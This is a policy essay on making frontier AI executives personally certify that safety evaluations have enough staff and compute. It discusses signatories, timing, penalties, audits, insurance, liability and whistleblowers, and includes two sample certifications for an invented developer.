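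A fully staffed team can still do poor work, and even good work can miss a danger. Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluations can demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, since a model may behave differently in a slightly different setting. Coverage of 100% therefore means only that the company didn't skip tests for lack of people, and a certification shouldn't suggest that this makes the model safe. Outside testers could check the quality of the work by repeating one randomly chosen evaluation and seeing whether they find abilities the company's team missed.

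Evaluations are only part of safety work. Bengio and colleagues want developers to make "if-then" commitments, which specify the safety measures a company will take if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. These commitments also produce a list of work. If a developer has promised stronger protection against theft at a capability level it expects its next model to reach, it can estimate how many engineers that protection needs and whether they will finish in time. But no framework can list open-ended alignment research task by task.

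### One signature or two

The best argument for having the chief executive sign alone is that it keeps responsibility with one person, the one with the most power over the budget. With two signatures, each signatory can say they relied on the other. But few chief executives know how long an evaluation should take, and one who signs alone can choose not to ask for the head of safety's opinion.

The head of safety could certify the list of work and the estimate of the resources it needs, and the chief executive could certify what the company has supplied. If the head of safety honestly estimates that the work needs 3,000 hours and the chief executive provides 2,160, only the chief executive would have to answer for the gap.

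This also makes good candidates less likely to refuse to be head of safety, since they would be accountable for an estimate and not for a budget someone else set. The law should protect an estimate that turns out wrong if it was based on past records. Some candidates would still decline, particularly those who dislike dealing with lawyers. Chief executives are a smaller worry, since they have been signing certifications under Sarbanes-Oxley for 24 years and listed companies can still fill the job.

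Another objection is that certification hides dissent, because weeks of argument end in one agreed text. New York's cybersecurity rule has no procedure for a disagreement between its two signatories. A better rule would let the company file on time with the head of safety's disagreement attached. This would give the head of safety less power than a veto, but the chief executive would have less reason to look for a more compliant replacement. If a head of safety left in the months before a filing, the rule could require the company to tell the regulator and let the departing officer send a statement.

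Evaluation teams should be able to do the same. Their original requests, before any manager trimmed them, could go to the board and the regulator as an annex. Teams might then ask for twice what they need, but comparing their past requests with the hours they used would expose that fairly quickly.

### Every year or before each release

A yearly certification takes little work and suits things that change slowly, such as hiring plans and the budget for safety research. But it could miss the period when safety teams are under the most pressure. A developer might have ample staff on average over the year and still give one important model only a week of testing.

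Developers can also reassign resources quickly. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Chips assigned to evaluations could be serving customers the next day. A release certification would therefore have to cover the whole testing period and include a duty to report any change that leaves the plan short of resources.

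*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view. It warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, and extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident.

A release is harder to define. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers already update their models almost every week. Nobody would want a signature for each update, but a rule that covered only new model names would let a company introduce a much stronger model in small steps. The simplest rule is probably to require a signature whenever the company's framework requires a full set of evaluations, and to limit how long a series of updates can go without one. Widespread internal use should also count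 as a release, since a model can cause harm before customers have access to it.

The timing of the signature matters even more than its frequency. In the invented example, the company can fix the shortage fairly easily six weeks before release by borrowing evaluators or moving the date. Just before release, admitting the same shortage would mean delaying a launch that customers already expect, so executives would have much more reason to hide it. Executives should sign the main certification before testing begins, as a forecast. A short second certification before release would confirm that the work was done.

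Preparing the signed documents would take staff time. A developer with four major releases a year would file nine, including the yearly one. If each took 40 staff-hours, the total would be 360 hours, or 30 hours per person for a team of 12. Most of this work should fall on finance and legal staff, and a company that already plans its evaluations properly would have most of the figures.

### What the signatory should have to check

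A law could punish only executives who knew that a certification was false. The argument for this is that it is fairer, because judgements about safety are uncertain and a court looking back after a disaster may think a shortage of resources was obvious when it wasn't. But executives could then protect themselves by not asking whether safety work had enough resources. A reasonable-inquiry test, like the British one, prevents this.

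Lawyers could turn reasonable inquiry into a checklist. A short compulsory list would still be useful if its items were hard to complete without learning something. The chief executive might have to read the teams' original requests, see a list of tests that ran late or not at all before the last release, and speak to some of the evaluators without their managers present. Completing the list wouldn't be a full defence. An executive who signed a clean certification after three evaluators said testing was badly understaffed would not have made a reasonable inquiry.

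An AI agent might compile the staffing figures, summarise the teams' requests or draft the certification. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, points out that Sarbanes-Oxley assumed a person had made each important decision and could explain it, but a lawyer can't question a model under oath. Frontier developers use agents more than almost any other companies do, so the certification should name a person who checked each important figure against the underlying records.

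Congress may create a use for these records anyway. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were discussing letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A comparison of the work required with the capacity to do it would be an obvious part of that proof.

### What to publish

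Evaluators, former staff and rival companies can contradict a false certification only if they can see it. According to the letter published by ARI, neither the public nor lawmakers can currently tell whether developers keep their own safety commitments. But executives will admit more to a regulator than they will publicly. Listed companies that had disclosed weak financial controls fared worse after an accounting failure than those that had not disclosed theirs. In New York, acknowledgments of noncompliance go only to the regulator.

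Developers would also object that the documents reveal secrets. A signature reveals almost nothing, but from a full annex rivals could learn when a new model is coming, and attackers could learn which dangers the company had tested least. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summarised or redacted audit reports while boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full version. A certification could work the same way. The public would see who signed, the lowest coverage figure, whether the signatory admitted a shortfall and the deadline for fixing it. Only the regulator and the board would see the breakdown by type of danger.

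Publication could also be delayed if a developer admits a shortfall before testing and promises not to release or widely use the model until it has fixed the problem. The public loses little by learning of the shortfall a few weeks later, and the delay would make it easier to admit. The developer should still tell the regulator at once.

A developer could start without any new law by including a resourcing certification in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies do this with their compute disclosures, then move them to a channel with more serious liability. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which wouldn't deter a large developer, but a published false statement would give the state something specific to investigate.

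### Civil or criminal penalties

The main argument for criminal liability is that prison is the one penalty a company or an insurer can't take on for an executive. But prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and they will rarely try to do so over whether 12 evaluators were enough. Criminal penalties may also frighten honest executives into vague language. Civil penalties need less proof and can apply to carelessness, so it makes sense to use them for certifications signed without reasonable inquiry and to keep criminal penalties for deliberate lies.

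By the earlier arithmetic, if the chance of a penalty is 6%, the loss would have to exceed $2.5 million ($150,000 / 0.06) to deter an executive who would lie only to avoid an awkward board meeting. If admitting the shortfall would delay a release and cost the executive a $1 million bonus, the loss would have to be almost $17 million. A rule that makes executives lose money for admitting a shortfall therefore needs much heavier penalties for lying. These figures are invented, but few regulators have imposed anything like $17 million on an individual for carelessness.

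Some of what a signatory stands to lose could be deferred pay, as in Australia. The law could cancel the deferred part of their bonus whenever a regulator found that they had signed without proper inquiry, so that the employer would not make the decision.

### Two sample certifications

The invented developer, here called Example AI, could use wording like this after adding five evaluators and confirming that it has enough specialists:

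> **Clean certification**
>
> Example AI's safety framework requires ten evaluations before it releases Model A. The head of safety estimates that they need 3,000 staff-hours. For the six weeks from 1 March 2027, I have assigned 17 evaluators who can supply 3,060 hours, and the specialists, compute and model access in the attached plan. None of these evaluators has other duties during the hours counted. We have not dropped or shortened any evaluation since our last major release. I have read the teams' original requests and spoken privately with five evaluators. After this inquiry, I certify that these resources are enough to complete the plan. I will report any shortfall within five working days.
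>
> *Chief executive*
>
> I prepared the estimate from recorded times for our last release. It covers all the work our framework requires. I have no disagreement to attach.
>
> *Head of safety*

If the company still had 12 evaluators, it could file this instead:

> **Qualified certification**
>
> Example AI's safety framework requires ten evaluations before it releases Model A. The head of safety estimates that they need 3,000 staff-hours. The 12 evaluators I have assigned can supply 2,160 hours in the six weeks planned, which is 72%. These resources are not enough. I have extended testing to nine weeks, which will supply 3,240 hours. Example AI will not release Model A, or use it widely inside the company, until all ten evaluations are complete. I have told the board, and I will report our progress on 12 April 2027.
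>
> *Chief executive*
>
> I prepared the estimate from recorded times for our last release. I agree that nine weeks should be enough if no evaluator leaves.
>
> *Head of safety*

The chief executive certifies numbers, specific actions and a conclusion about one plan, so an investigator would have several separate statements to check. Neither text uses the word "adequate" or the phrase "to the best of my knowledge". The sentences about other duties and dropped evaluations follow Dean and Larsen's suggestion that compute disclosures state explicitly that the company isn't using certain known tricks. The nine weeks include a small margin over the calculated eight and a third.

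Accounting Today lists four kinds of audit opinion on company accounts: unqualified, qualified, adverse and disclaimer. An adverse opinion means the accounts are not fairly presented, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide. A certification rule might need equivalents of both, so that a chief executive who has a shortfall and no plan to fix it can't call the certification qualified, and a new chief executive who finds no usable records can say so. To stop executives from using missing records as an excuse, the rule could allow a disclaimer only once and require the company to have the records by the next filing.

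### A fixed minimum share

A law could set a numerical minimum instead of requiring a judgment of adequacy. Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, tentatively propose minimum shares of compute, for example 25% for safety research and 70% for serving customers.

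The invented developer described earlier has 1,000 units of compute and uses 600 for research and development and 30 for safety research. If compute stood in for the whole budget, the proposal for a third of research and development would require 200 units for safety, and the other proposal would require 250. Either would be more than six times what the developer uses now. Either would also be a large increase for Anthropic, which reported using about 6% of its research compute for safety research.

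Neither number is based on a list of the work that needs doing. Bengio and colleagues justify theirs as comparable to spending on capabilities, while Lifland and colleagues mainly want to slow AI development. Their two minimums would leave only 50 of the 1,000 units for everything else, including training better models.

Lifland and colleagues propose a clever way to spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety research. The company would publish, with limited exceptions, all the code and results from the compute it counts as safety compute. It would then have little reason to use that compute for valuable capability research, and outsiders could spot flagrant abuse. This wouldn't work well for some evaluations, because a company shouldn't publish, for example, a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

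A minimum share is easy to certify, because an executive can sign for a percentage and an auditor can check it. It would suit open-ended research, which has no list of tasks. It could give false assurance about evaluations, since a developer could devote a quarter of its compute to safety research and still have only 12 evaluators for a job that needs 17.

### Auditors and insurers

Independent audits have more political support than executive certification. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory outside reviews. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would stop developers from evaluating their own work.

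Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which auditors would see records of compute allocation and governance and interview staff. This would give them most of what they would need to check a resourcing certification. The audits could provide four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would have more access and rely less on the company's statements. Only the highest level could rule out significant deception, and the top two aren't yet feasible.

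An audit therefore can't replace a signature for now. Auditors still depend on what the company tells them, so it is useful for someone to be personally liable for its accuracy. An audit also makes a false certification more likely to be discovered. For example, an auditor could ask evaluators how many hours they worked, compare their answers with the chief executive's figures, and report any difference.

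Audits are weakened when developers choose and pay the auditor, as they may. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer would risk its own money on its judgement of the developer. An insurer might well ask for the staffing comparison before setting a price. But insurers limit their payouts, so they have less reason to care about the worst disasters. Brundage and colleagues would keep auditors but oversee them, requiring disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and giving a body the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

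### Making developers pay for disasters

Another approach is to let the company set its own safety budget and make it pay for any harm it causes. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model law under which frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The law would cover events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause at least $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure.

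The advantage is that the company has an incentive to work out how many evaluators are enough, so no official has to decide. But a company can't lose more than it has. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion. A developer with $200 billion of assets would bear an expected loss of only $2 billion, so it would tend to spend too little on prevention. Executives may discount even the $2 billion if they expect to have left before any disaster happens.

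Strict liability could make executives more willing to admit in a certification that safety work is under-resourced. Under ordinary negligence law, a signed admission that testing was understaffed helps victims prove carelessness, which gives executives a reason not to sign it. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, so the admission adds little to their case. The benefit would be partial, because the model law still allows negligence claims and covers only very large harms.

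Ball proposes nearly the reverse. Developers could choose to be certified by government-authorised private bodies, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That gives companies a reason to accept scrutiny, but it removes some of the pressure from liability. A legislature that took this route could make the protection depend on a truthful resourcing certification, so that a company would lose it by signing a false one, which might deter companies more than any fine.

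### Protecting the people who know

Whistleblower protection is the easiest provision to add and perhaps the most valuable. An evaluator whose tests the company cancelled knows more than an auditor will learn in two weeks. Without a certification, the evaluator may have nothing illegal to report, because no law sets the size of a safety team. If an executive has certified that 17 people are working full time on ten evaluations, the evaluator has a specific claim to dispute.

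Many staff seem willing to speak. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies publicly asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. But accusing one's own chief executive is much riskier than signing a group letter, so a rule could protect evaluators who report to the regulator without going to their managers first. It could also pay them a share of any penalty, as the False Claims Act did for the former Illumina director.

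### The "Sarbanes-Oxley for AI" proposal

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a February 2026 preprint, proposes personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls for AI developers, all modelled on the 2002 Act. It argues that developers, like the companies behind the accounting scandals, know far more than outsiders, have reasons to mislead them, and report on themselves without outside checks.

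The comparison of incentives is convincing, and the preprint is right to combine the signature with an auditor and a regulator. The comparison is weaker on standards, because an AI auditor would have to judge claims about "deployment readiness" with no agreed definition. The Act's record is also mixed, and Cunningham complained to Congress that it too often puts process before performance. An AI version that copied the Act's institutions without a checkable standard could easily do worse.

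The proposal is incomplete as a resourcing rule. It addresses whether companies tell the truth about capabilities, safety evaluations and readiness for deployment, but its abstract doesn't mention staff, compute or budgets. An executive could truthfully certify the results of seven evaluations without revealing that the company had cancelled three others for lack of staff. Adding a comparison of the required safety work with the company's capacity to do it would fix this without changing the rest of the design.

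Much of the preprint is about chatbots that seem human. It links them to suicides and psychosis, and proposes requiring companies to disclose the features that make them seem human. Testing for those harms requires clinicians more than biologists or security experts. A resourcing certification could cover this testing too, but only at developers whose frameworks include it.

The preprint also proposes forbidding companies from avoiding responsibility by treating an AI system as a legal person. The Future of Life Institute's model law similarly bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that an AI model acted on its own. The same principle should apply to the certification, so that an executive who signs a false staffing figure can't blame the AI agent that compiled it.
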